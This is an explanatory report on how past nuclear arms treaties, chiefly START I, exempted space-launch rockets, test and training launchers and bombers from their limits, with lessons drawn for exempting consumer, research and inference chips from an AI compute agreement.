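# Exempted categories in arms treaties and the case for exempting consumer, research and inference chips

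## What does it mean to exempt something from an arms treaty?

A strategic arms treaty caps the number of long-range nuclear weapons that a country may hold. An exemption is a rule that keeps an item outside the cap even though it looks very much like the weapons the cap covers, such as a silo where missile crews train or an old missile standing outside a museum. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) wrote many exemptions into their nuclear agreements. People now drafting agreements to limit the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of choice about whether to exempt gaming graphics cards, university computers and chips that only run finished AI models.

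Most of the treaties cover ICBMs (long-range ballistic missiles launched from land), SLBMs (the submarine-launched equivalent) and heavy bombers. These are called "delivery vehicles" because they deliver warheads. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or truck that fires a missile.

### The treaties and where they stand

Seven agreements are relevant here, and none is in force today. The limits and most of the dates below come from a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

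| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | ICBM silos (1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet) and submarine launch tubes | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Interceptors against ballistic missiles: 200 a side, later 100 | Ended after the US withdrawal in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,250 delivery vehicles a side | Never entered into force |
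| INF Treaty | 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended after the US withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads a side | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads a side; no multiple-warhead ICBMs | Never entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, 800 launchers and bombers (deployed or not) | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

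Russia says it still keeps to New START's limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe the central limits informally for another year, but they reached no deal. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, the treaty lapsed without a formal American reply, while Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that President Donald Trump "turned down" the offer. Six days after the treaty lapsed, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Moscow would respect the limits only as long as Washington did. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to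 Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Two days after that meeting, Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed a very simple arms limit. Each of the three countries would pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and would state publicly which of its systems count. There would be no inspections.

Even a count of delivery vehicles depends on what is left out. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or about 642 if it loaded its 150 empty launchers. START I counted a finished silo as holding a missile whether or not one was inside. New START's limit of 700 covered only missiles in place, so an empty silo fell outside it. China is under 700 by either rule, but counting the empty launchers raises its total by almost a third without any change in its forces.

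### Four ways out of a limit

The simplest way to exempt an item from a treaty limit is to define the limited category so that it excludes the item. Article III of the *START I Treaty* exempts interceptors this way. The treaty's limits on ballistic missiles do not apply to a type of missile that a country developed and tested solely to hit objects that are not on the Earth's surface. New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, has nearly the same clause.

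Definitions can also leave something out by accident, or seem to. New START's protocol described a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Railway wagons are not self-propelled, so critics asked whether Russia could put ICBMs on trains and leave them uncounted. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) sets out the reply that a broader definition in the same protocol covered any device for launching an ICBM, including one on rails. That reply looks right to me as a matter of drafting, but the definition of a mobile launcher would not have been enough on its own.

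A treaty can also exempt items by purpose, as START I did with museum pieces. Missiles, launchers and bombers that either side had put on static display before signing were exempt from the treaty's limits, though the parties had to list them. For items put on display later, the treaty instead capped each side at 20 missiles, 20 launchers, 20 launch canisters and 20 bombers.

A capped allowance is a separate ceiling like this one on items that a country keeps for a stated purpose. Test aircraft also had a capped allowance. START I let each side keep 20 heavy bombers for testing, and New START cut the number to ten. START I also set a separate cap on launchers at space launch sites.

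Finally, an owner can convert an item by altering it so that it moves to another category or no longer counts. The American B-1 bomber still counted under START I after it stopped carrying nuclear weapons, because the United States had never put it through that treaty's conversion procedure. New START made removal easier by releasing a whole bomber type once its owner had converted or eliminated the last nuclear-equipped aircraft of that type. The Congressional Research Service notes that this gave the United States a way to remove the B-1 from the count.

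An item exempt from one limit in a treaty can still count towards another, so a claim that it is exempt should specify the limit. New START's definition of a deployed launcher left out launchers used for testing or training and those at space launch sites, so missiles in them did not count towards the limit of 700. The launchers still counted towards the limit of 800.

### Declared purpose and measurable property

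A property-based exemption depends on a feature of the item that somebody else can measure, while a purpose-based exemption depends on what the owner says the item is for. An owner can state different purposes for two physically identical items, and can change a stated purpose overnight.

START I's negotiators seem to have accepted a declared purpose mainly where another safeguard supported it. They allowed each side 60 training launchers, which could hold only training models of missiles. Because a mobile training launcher might join the operational force, it had to be incapable of launching an ICBM and to differ from an operational launcher in ways that satellites and other remote sensors could observe. Training silos cannot move, so the negotiators settled for limiting their location and number, with no more than one at each silo base for each type of ICBM there.

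Elsewhere they relied on an object's history. Once a country had flight-tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier, whatever the country said about an individual missile. Any type of long-range cruise missile that had flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear. A later type could avoid that label only if it was non-nuclear and inspectors could tell it apart from the nuclear ones.

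Property tests work only if the harmless version differs from the dangerous one. Where it does not, somebody has to modify it, as with the training vehicles, and that costs money.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty, a short US–Russian agreement, capped deployed strategic warheads at between 1,700 and 2,200 a side. It contained no definitions or counting rules, so each government in effect decided for itself what was exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States counted bomber weapons stored near bombers at their bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons, on the ground that none were aboard an aircraft.

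### Why negotiators leave things out

START I's articles set out the allowances without giving reasons for them, so part of the explanation has to be inferred. Some of the reasons are easy to infer. A country that may keep 1,600 delivery vehicles will want to train crews and run occasional test flights, and neither side was likely to give these up. A retired missile that can put a satellite into orbit has a civilian use, so its owner would rather not destroy it.

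Bargaining is better documented. The United States did not want the B-1 to count under New START, and the two governments wrote an agreed statement under which it would show Russia, in a one-time exhibition, that the aircraft could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia pressed for lighter rules on mobile ICBMs because the old restrictions affected only Russian forces. The United States agreed, partly because 15 years of START I had given it confidence in its count of those missiles.

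A treaty may also leave out things that inspectors cannot count. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors find none to count there. The Congressional Research Service explains that the parties needed an arbitrary number and chose to count each bomber as one warhead. Some American bombers could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the parties deliberately left most of such a bomber's possible load uncounted.

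Parties also write stricter rules when they fear cheating more. The Congressional Research Service contrasts START I, which was shaped by Cold War suspicion, with New START, whose negotiators worried less about preventing every form of evasion and more about continuing to cooperate. They could be more lenient because they had a long record of inspections. Rivals signing a first agreement on AI hardware would have no such record, which is a reason to treat START I as the closer model and to be careful about borrowing New START's easier terms.

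### The AI hardware in question

Training sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common approximation, a standard language model needs about six FLOP per parameter for every fragment of text in training, and about two in inference. Inference sends the text through the model once. Training does that too, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the first step. A chip that is good at inference can therefore often do at least some training, so the label "for inference only" may describe how the owner plans to use the chip more than what the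 chip can do.

An AI chip is a processor suited to either job. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), such as Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Google's TPU is another kind. A consumer GPU, sold for gaming or desktop use, performs the same sort of arithmetic but generally has less memory and slower connections to other chips.

Memory matters because a chip has to hold the model, or its share of the model, while running it. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least two of them unless its owner compresses it.

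When several chips share a model, they have to pass results to one another. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data they can pass per second. Nvidia's links move up to 900 gigabytes a second in and out of an H100, about 7,200 times the eighth of a gigabyte a second that a one-gigabit home internet line carries. This difference is the main reason a thousand gaming cards in a thousand homes are not equivalent to a thousand H100s in one building, although the gap is narrower with training methods that rarely exchange data.

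To compare chips, US export officials use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 494.5 MacTOPS:

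2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

On 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so the score hardly changes. The formula uses the "non-sparse" speed, which does not count the gain from a shortcut for skipping zeros. With the shortcut, the advertised speed doubles.

One H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,824, so a chip with a TPP of 31,648 counts as two. Drafters can write limits in this unit, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, did when it set a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in its draft agreement. TPP is the kind of measurable property that START I's negotiators wanted, but it captures only arithmetic speed. Two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in memory and interconnect bandwidth, and so in how useful they are when a few thousand are connected.

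US export controls are a working example of sorting AI hardware into controlled and exempt categories. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licences to send chips above set performance levels to China. In October 2023, it added total processing performance (TPP) as a measure, along with a purpose test that treats some chips differently if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

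## Did a missile used to launch satellites still count?

A retired ICBM with an extra stage can make a cheap space launch vehicle, because an ICBM already reaches about seven kilometres a second and a satellite in low orbit needs a little under eight. Both the United States and Russia have used old missiles this way. START I treated such a rocket as an ICBM until launch, but did not count it towards the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles while it stood at a declared launch site. The treaty instead capped the number of these sites and their launchers.

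### The first stage counts as the missile

A long-range missile is a stack of stages that burn in turn and fall away. Article III, paragraph 3, in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* specifies which part to count. If a country stored and moved a type of missile in stages, each first stage counted as one missile. If it kept the type assembled, each assembled missile counted as one, together with its launch canister (the tube that stores and launches it) if it had one.

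The treaty counted American and Soviet missiles differently because the two sides stored them differently. According to the official US commentary on the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, all American missiles came under the rule for missiles kept in stages, which counted each first stage as a missile. The Soviets kept their ICBMs, apart from the old SS-13, whole in canisters, and their submarine missiles whole without canisters. A Minuteman first stage stored on its own therefore counted as a missile, but a second stage did not. The first stage is a sensible thing to count because it is the largest part and every missile has exactly one.

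The drafters also considered that an owner might take apart a missile it normally kept whole. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, another part of the US commentary, if a first stage was found on its own outside a short list of places, such as factories and elimination sites, every missile of that type would from then on count by its first stage, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

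In September 1995 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the treaty's parties settled practical questions, applied the first-stage rule to space rockets. A space launch vehicle that used the first stage of a listed ICBM or SLBM came under the treaty as a missile of that type, but one that used only upper stages did not come under the treaty. The ruling is number 21 in the U.S. Department of State's *JCIC Joint Statements*.

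In an agreed statement, the negotiators had already exempted one research rocket by name from all of START I. This was the American STARS booster, which combined a new third stage with the first two stages of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile that the United States no longer deployed.

### Where the launcher stands

The limit of 1,600 applied only to deployed missiles, and a missile was deployed only if it was, or was deemed to be, in a deployed launcher. The U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines a deployed silo as any ICBM silo except one used for testing, one used for training or one at a space launch facility. Mobile launchers at a space launch facility were not deployed launchers either. A missile in a silo at a space launch facility was therefore non-deployed, and its warheads did not count toward the limit of 6,000.

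The exemption had a tight boundary. Article IV allowed each side:

- five space launch facilities, none of them overlapping an ICBM base;
- 20 ICBM and SLBM launchers across all of those facilities, of which no more than ten could be silos or mobile launchers;
- no more missiles at a facility than it had launchers.

The parties could change the first two limits by agreement. Each facility also had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for silo or rail-mobile ICBMs and from any area where road-mobile ICBMs operated.

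The lower limit on silos and mobile launchers still allowed additional open launch pads, probably because an extra pad adds little to a country's forces. A silo protects a missile and a truck can hide it, but a missile on an open pad is easy to see and destroy.

At satellite launch sites, neither side could flight-test a missile carrying a reentry vehicle, the part that brings a warhead back down through the atmosphere. The treaty defined a flight test as the launch and subsequent flight of a missile, so launching a satellite on an old ICBM legally counted as a flight test of that ICBM. The owner had to give notice, broadcast the missile's in-flight measurements and later hand over recordings. It could encrypt the broadcasts on only a small quota of flights each year. These duties no longer applied to the satellite once it reached orbit or escaped the Earth's gravity, so a communications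 satellite could encrypt its signals.

Launch notices also help prevent a rocket carrying a satellite from being mistaken for the start of an attack. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls advance notice of missile and space launches one of the most important tools now available for reducing nuclear risk.

Inspectors had no right to visit space launch facilities, according to the US commentary. This was the weakest point in the arrangement, because each side had to rely on satellites, notices and flight data to know what the other was doing there.

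### One missile from silo to orbit

Russia's Dnepr rocket is a modified SS-18, the largest Soviet ICBM. START I limited each side to 154 heavy missiles carrying 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile. The table shows how the treaty's rules applied to one SS-18.

| Where the missile is | Does it count towards 1,600? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| On duty in its silo | Yes, with ten warheads towards 6,000 | It uses one of the 154 places for heavy ICBMs |
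| Out of the silo but still at the base | Yes | The treaty treats it as if it were still inside |
| In storage elsewhere | The missile does not, but the empty silo does | Russia must give notice of the move and complete it within 30 days |
| In storage after Russia destroys the silo | No | It is still an ICBM and may be kept only at certain kinds of site |
| At a factory, fitted out for a satellite | No | Russia must supply technical data on this kind of rocket in advance |
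| In a silo at a space launch facility | No | The silo uses one of the 20 launcher places and one of the ten for silos and mobile launchers |
| In flight | No | No reentry vehicle, and open flight data until the satellite is in orbit |
| After the launch | The missile no longer exists | The launch silo keeps its place in the allowance |

Russia's count fell only when it destroyed the old silo. Removing the missile, or announcing that it would carry satellites, saved nothing.

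START I limited non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers to 250, but set no overall limit on non-deployed missiles for silos. Russia's Start rocket (the name is unrelated to the treaty) was based on the mobile SS-25. Because the 1995 ruling treated it as an SS-25, each Start rocket would have counted toward the limit of 250 until it was launched.

A missile type became "retired" when its owner had converted or eliminated every launcher for it, except those used for testing or at launch sites. For most retired types, the treaty no longer limited where missiles could be kept or how many could be at a launch site, but the launchers remained subject to the caps. An SS-18 that Russia had removed from its silo did not qualify for these looser rules while other SS-18s remained on duty.

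This relief depended on telling missile types apart, which could be hard. The United States retired the Minuteman II in the 1990s and still deploys the Minuteman III. The commission's data list the same length, 6.5 metres, for the first stages of both missiles without their nozzles, so measuring length could not distinguish those stages.

### Pegasus and the rockets made from missiles

Pegasus is an American rocket that an aircraft carries into the air and drops before the rocket's engine lights. A B-52 bomber carried it on its first flight, in April 1990. START I banned air-to-surface ballistic missiles, meaning those with a range above 600 kilometres that an aircraft carries in order to launch them. Pegasus was physically similar to these missiles.

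On 7 January 1991 the United States gave Soviet negotiators a written statement that START I did not apply to the Pegasus satellite launcher, whose three stages were newly designed and manufactured. The treaty counted only a "weapon-delivery vehicle" as a "ballistic missile", and nobody had ever tested or deployed Pegasus as a weapon. The Soviet side accepted the statement.

This argument would not have applied to a former ICBM, because its type had already served as a weapon. Dropping one from an aeroplane, even to launch a satellite, would have broken the treaty unless the commission first agreed to it.

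The American Minotaur I, which first flew in 2000, shows how much a rocket's status under START I depended on its first stage. It combined the first two stages of a Minuteman II with two upper stages developed for Pegasus. START I did not restrict those upper stages on a Pegasus, but it treated the whole Minotaur as a Minuteman II. The treaty likewise treated Russia's Dnepr, Rockot (from the SS-19) and Start-1 (from the SS-25) as the missiles they were built from, since each kept its missile's first stage.

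The treaty set conditions even on newly built space rockets if they were carried on trucks or railway wagons. Satellites and other remote sensors had to be able to tell them apart from mobile ICBMs. A country could not make or store more of these rockets than its space launches required, or keep them at a mobile missile base. Neither side had such a system in 1991. According to the commentary, a country that met these conditions would not need the other's permission.

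Pegasus was exempt because it had never been tested as a weapon. A single such test would have made every Pegasus a weapon-delivery vehicle. I think this makes the exemption much safer than one based on stated purpose, because the owner could not test the missile as a weapon and keep the exemption.

### How the parties adjusted the rules

The Start rocket caused the first difficulty. Russia kept each SS-25 fully assembled in a canister, but the version of Start that the commission considered was too long to keep in one piece, so its canister came in two sections. One held the SS-25's first two stages and a new stage, and the other held the SS-25's third stage and a second new stage. Under a strict reading of the treaty, this separated a first stage from the rest of its missile, which could have changed the counting rule for every SS-25.

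The 1995 statement allowed this exact layout, as long as the two sections stayed together until preparation for launch. It covered rockets that had left the Votkinsk factory since 1 March 1995, almost seven months before the statement. The parties would decide on any similar rocket case by case.

Under START I, a missile with a different number of stages from its predecessors was a new type of ICBM. In the same statement, the parties agreed not to treat modified space rockets as new types, provided that nobody flight-tested them with a reentry vehicle. Without that condition, a country could have developed a more powerful missile and called it a space rocket. In 1999 the parties also listed ten kinds of technical data that an owner had to supply in advance, including the rocket's length, number of stages, launcher and fuelled weight.

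START I barred the parties from basing strategic weapons abroad, which complicated launches from other countries. Under the 1995 statement, a space rocket at a foreign launch site was not considered "based" there, but the party that owned it had to keep ownership and control. Under a 1999 statement, that party had to bring its launchers home before closing the site. It could destroy used canisters at the site, in the open and visible to satellites.

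The limits changed only once, on 17 July 2001. Agreement 45, in the U.S. Department of State's *JCIC Agreements*, raised the limit on silos and mobile launchers at space launch facilities from ten to 12, of which no more than ten could be mobile. The overall limit of 20 launchers did not change, so the two extra silos counted toward it.

### Two arguments over launch sites

Russia cut a space launch facility out of its test range for submarine missiles at Nenoksa, on the White Sea, which took that ground out of the area American inspectors could visit. The revised site plan was dated 5 December 1994, but the United States accepted it only in March 2000. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000) records the American understanding that U.S. inspectors could enter the removed area once, during their next inspection of the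 test range.

The United States also put on record that a 1994 statement on changing a facility's function covered only whole facilities. To change the function of part of a facility, a country had to redraw the facility's boundary and declare the excluded part as a new site or as an addition to another site.

A harder case arose at Dombarovsky, an active SS-18 base in southern Russia from which Russia planned to launch satellites. *Dombarovsky and START I* (2005), a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that tracks the country's arsenal, pointed out that the plan conflicted with Article IV. In July 2004 the base had 52 active silos spread over roughly 150 by 130 kilometres. It would be hard to put a launch site there without overlapping the base, and impossible to keep the site 100 kilometres away from it.

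START I let a country turn part of an ICBM base into a launch site, but only if it closed the rest of the base. The country had to remove the weapons, destroy every silo outside the part it was keeping, accept a final inspection and never reopen the base. This option did not suit Russia, which wanted to keep Dombarovsky in service.

The website also suggested that Russia could launch from Dombarovsky without declaring a space launch facility at all. Russia would give up the exemption, so the silos would still count towards the treaty's limits. The author knew of no explicit ban on launching satellites from an ordinary missile base, and expected the United States to allow some leeway.

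The first Dnepr from Dombarovsky flew in July 2006, while START I was still in force, and carried a test module built by the American company Bigelow Aerospace. It is not clear how the two governments settled the legal point. If the silo stayed in the count, the launch did little harm to the treaty's limits, because Russia gained no uncounted launcher.

### START II and New START

START II would have required both sides to eliminate their launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs, or convert them for single-warhead missiles, by 1 January 2003. It exempted launchers at space launch facilities, except those for heavy ICBMs. Russia could therefore have kept its launchers for Rockot at these facilities but not those for Dnepr, which was a converted SS-18, a heavy ICBM. The treaty never entered into force, and Dnepr launches continued.

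New START kept the first-stage rule almost word for word (treaty text reproduced by Aspenia Online, 2010). The main change was that launchers at space sites now counted toward the general limit of 800, so a country that wanted another one had to keep it within the same total as its bombers, silos and submarine tubes.

### Did the exemption hold?

On the public evidence, it did. The disputes described here were about boundaries, canisters and distances, and none involved weapons hidden at a launch site. The evidence is limited because inspectors could not routinely enter the sites and the commission did much of its work in private.

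The allowance was probably safe mainly because it was small. If Russia had secretly armed an SS-18 in each of 12 launch-site silos, it would have gained 120 warheads, or 2 per cent of the treaty's limit of 6,000. Arming all 20 permitted launchers would have added 200, about 3 per cent. The United States could accept that risk even without inspections.

The exemption also gave owners little reason to lie about a missile's purpose, because it was still classed as a missile whatever they planned to do with it. An old silo counted until its owner destroyed it. An AI agreement could copy this by keeping every exempt chip on the register and capping the number of chips at each exempt site. Compliance would be much harder to check, since satellites can photograph missile silos but not the inside of a server room.

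Demand for converted missiles was also too low to strain the rule much. Dnepr flew only 22 times between 1999 and 2015, and neither country needed thousands of rockets made from old missiles. By contrast, gaming graphics cards sell in the tens of millions every year, so a cap low enough to make cheating unimportant would also exclude most of the people an exemption is meant to help.

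## How many weapons could be kept for testing and training?

START I also left test and training launchers outside its limit of 1,600, and it allowed far more of them than the 20 launchers allowed at satellite launch sites. A test launcher fires real missiles, so a country with a large stock of them has a reserve force. Crews use a training launcher to practise with a dummy missile, and it becomes a weapon only if somebody can load and fire a real one. Treaties between the world wars similarly let navies keep a few old battleships as training ships.

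The rules tightened, loosened, and then tightened again. The ABM Treaty set a firm number in 1972, SALT II went back to a looser rule in 1979, and START I capped almost everything in 1991. New START later counted test and training launchers within its overall total.

| Treaty | Item | Cap for each side | Location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Launchers for testing interceptors | 15 | Existing test ranges, or new ones agreed by both sides |
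| SALT II | Test and training launchers | No number, but growth had to stay below 15% | Replacements for ICBM launchers at test ranges had to stay at test ranges |
| SALT II | Aircraft for testing long-range cruise missiles and air-launched ballistic missiles | 16 | None |
| START I | Test launchers | 45 (25 fixed, 20 mobile), falling after seven years to 40 (20 of each) | Test ranges, at least 100 km from ICBM bases and deployment areas |
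| START I | ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35, falling after seven years to 25 | Test ranges |
| START I | Training launchers | 60 | Silos only at silo bases (one per missile type) and training facilities |
| START I | Real mobile launchers at training facilities | 40 | Could not leave the facility with a dummy missile aboard |
| START I | Test heavy bombers | 20 | Flight test centres and bomber factories |
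| START I | Training bombers, non-nuclear bombers and former bombers | 75 in total | Training bombers only at training facilities |
| New START | Test and training launchers | No separate cap, but they counted towards 800 | Test launchers at test ranges; training launchers at missile or submarine bases and training facilities |
| New START | Test heavy bombers | 10, which also counted towards 800 | Flight test centres |

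### A number in 1972, a percentage in 1979

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) exempted equipment used for development or testing and located at an approved test range. The American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Each side could have up to 15 launchers across all its ranges, equal to 7.5 per cent of the 200 launchers that the treaty first allowed for defence. A 1974 protocol halved the defence limit to 100 but kept the test limit at 15, which raised the ratio to 15 per cent.

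The article did not limit how many interceptors could be stored beside those launchers. Article V partly made up for this by banning systems for reloading a launcher quickly. The launchers' location was probably a stronger safeguard, because an interceptor of that period could defend only the region around it, and one launched from a Pacific atoll could not protect American cities.

The same exemption is riskier for offensive missiles, because an ICBM can reach its target from a test range. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), nevertheless had a weaker rule. Article VII of the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) already had the heading "Test and training launchers exception". The final Article VII exempted these launchers, along with launchers for space vehicles, from the overall limit if their owner used them "only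 for testing or training".

The two sides promised "no significant increase" in test and training launchers instead of agreeing on a number. An agreed statement defined a significant increase as 15 per cent or more, but neither the article nor its agreed statements gave a starting figure or a date from which to measure. A country could have added 14 per cent, waited, and argued that another 14 per cent was insignificant too, for a total increase of about 30 per cent.

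SALT II had other safeguards. It barred both sides from converting exempt launchers into ones that counted, and any building work on ICBM launchers at test ranges had to be for testing or training. The agreed statements listed the existing ICBM test ranges, two in the United States (in California and Florida) and two in the Soviet Union (at Tyura-Tam and Plesetsk). Either side could add a range by notifying the other, whereas the ABM Treaty had required the other side's agreement.

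The SALT II negotiators evidently did not accept that a launcher was harmless because it stood at a test range. Tyura-Tam also had 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles, which send a warhead through part of an orbit before bringing it down on a target. The treaty banned these missiles. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the launchers within eight months and allowed it to convert the other six for testing.

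SALT II limited each side to 16 aeroplanes equipped to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles, and one could be replaced only if it was destroyed or dismantled. Most of these aircraft also had to look different, in ways related to their function, from similar aircraft that could not carry the missiles. The treaty never entered into force, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, both sides honoured its terms until 1986.

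### What START I's ceilings were meant to prevent

START I identified test launchers by their location, which can be checked by satellite, rather than by their owner's declared use, as SALT II had. The treaty definitions published by the U.S. Department of State describe a test launcher as an ICBM or SLBM launcher located within a test range, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

The US commentary on the main treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that the parties also capped the number of missiles at test ranges because those missiles could have added to the deployed force. They chose a number suitable for testing. After seven years, each side could have 40 test launchers but only 25 missiles at its test ranges. At least 15 launchers would therefore have been empty, unless the owner filled them with retired types of missile,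 most of which were exempt from the cap.

Training silos were harder to control. According to the commentary, unlike a mobile training launcher, a training silo might be able to launch a missile, and the United States could not have verified whether it could, even with very intrusive inspections. The treaty therefore relied on the caps and a ban on real missiles in training silos. The cap of 60 included even engineering models. The United States could keep up to four model silos at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, and each counted toward its 60.

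Crews also trained on real mobile launchers, which had a separate cap of 40. These could hold only dummy missiles while at a training facility. A dummy had to differ from a real missile in ways inspectors could see.

The caps on bombers depended on what the aircraft could carry. Each side could have up to 20 test bombers, which might be able to deliver nuclear weapons. Training bombers could not be equipped for nuclear weapons or other air-to-surface weapons. They shared a looser cap of 75 with bombers equipped only for conventional weapons and with "former heavy bombers", old bombers or similar airframes used for refuelling, reconnaissance or jamming. START I also kept nuclear weapons stores at least 100 kilometres from any training facility for heavy bombers, which made it harder to arm the trainers quickly. It did not apply this rule to flight test centres, although test bombers were the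 more dangerous aircraft.

### Why the caps came with locations and notices

A cap alone is hard to check. If training silos could be anywhere, an observer who found an unknown silo would have to work out whether it was one of the permitted 60. With a location rule, any silo outside the permitted locations is a violation, whatever the owner calls it.

The distance rules also slowed any attempt to add exempt missiles to the operational force. Test ranges had to be the same minimum distance from operational missiles as space launch facilities, and training facilities for missiles had to be at least 100 kilometres from test ranges. START I's notices of missile movements also helped, because the other side might not have been able to tell a routine transfer from a secret deployment using only a photograph of a missile in transit.

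Some tests needed more room, so START I allowed rail-mobile test launchers to leave their range. A trip could last no more than 30 days and had to begin and end at the same range. Each side could make six launcher trips a year, with only one train out at a time and no more than three launchers on it.

A mobile missile launcher on operational duty could also go to a test range. Its owner could count it as a test launcher or keep counting it towards the 1,600, in which case it could stay for at most 45 days. Either way, the launcher counted towards a limit.

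Dummy missiles were a weak point in this system. They did not have to stay at declared sites, and no one could tell by satellite whether a canister held a dummy or a real ICBM. The commentary (Federation of American Scientists copy) acknowledges that a canister at an undeclared site could raise a compliance concern. The owner would then be expected to help resolve it, perhaps by offering a special visit.

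What a treaty allowed could depend on how it defined a test range. SALT II listed Cape Canaveral as a test range. According to the commentary on the agreed statements, also kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the American Eastern Test Range there did not qualify under START I's narrower definition, which covered only land areas used for launching ICBMs or SLBMs.

### How much could full misuse have added?

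START I's final caps allowed 40 test launchers (2.5 per cent of the 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers), 60 training launchers (3.75 per cent) and 20 test bombers (1.25 per cent). Together these make 120 extra delivery vehicles, or 7.5 per cent.

The share of warheads could have been much larger. A force of 1,600 delivery vehicles with 6,000 warheads averages fewer than four warheads each, but a cheating country would choose its largest missiles. Suppose that it somehow loaded a ten-warhead missile into every test and training launcher, and armed every test bomber with the ten weapons that START I normally attributed to an American cruise-missile bomber:

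(40 + 60) × 10 + 20 × 10 = 1,200 warheads

That is 20 per cent of the limit of 6,000. It is also an extreme upper bound, because it assumes that all 60 training launchers were working silos. A more plausible cheat would arm the 25 missiles allowed at test ranges and the 20 test bombers:

25 × 10 + 20 × 10 = 450 warheads

This is 7.5 per cent of the warhead limit. Training silos at operational bases would have added a little more. Each silo base could keep two or four spare missiles of each type it operated, so it could fill its one training silo for that type without bringing in a missile from elsewhere. The limit of one training silo per type therefore did more to contain this risk than the overall cap of 60.

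Even the extreme case would probably not have changed the military balance much. At two warheads per silo, 1,200 warheads could cover 600 silos, roughly as many as the United States had. But Russia could already do that with the 1,540 warheads that START I allowed on its heavy missiles. More warheads would not have helped either side find submarines at sea, which could have retaliated. The missiles at test ranges would also have been easy targets, since both sides knew where the ranges were.

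The same allowances matter more when the main limit is lower. An extra 120 delivery vehicles would be 17 per cent of New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and an extra 450 warheads would be 29 per cent of its limit of 1,550. An agreement that reduced permitted AI computing over time would have the same problem if its exempt allowances stayed fixed.

### Counting the exempt launchers

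A ban is the extreme case, because the limit is zero and even one exempt launcher exceeds it. *START II* (1993) banned launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs and expressly included test and training launchers. Otherwise, a country could have kept working multiple-warhead silos by calling them test equipment.

START I allowed 100 test and training launchers on top of its main limit. New START kept the category but removed most of its benefit by counting these launchers toward a limit of 800 launchers and bombers. A country with the maximum of 700 deployed had 100 left for test launchers, training launchers, test bombers and everything else out of service, such as the tubes of a submarine under repair.

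If a country relabelled an operational silo as a training silo, its total under the limit of 800 stayed the same. Even so, Russia later objected to the United States calling some converted silos "training launchers".

New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* points out that New START limited launchers but apparently not the missiles outside them. START I had partly limited those missiles, allowing up to 25 at test ranges and 250 spares for mobile launchers. New START had no equivalent of either cap.

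The gap existed, but its importance depends on how quickly a country could use the spare missiles. A missile needs a launcher, and every launcher counted towards the limit of 800. Extra missiles could enlarge a first salvo only if empty launchers were available. They could allow a second salvo if the launchers survived the first exchange and crews had time to reload them.

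## When did a converted weapon stop counting?

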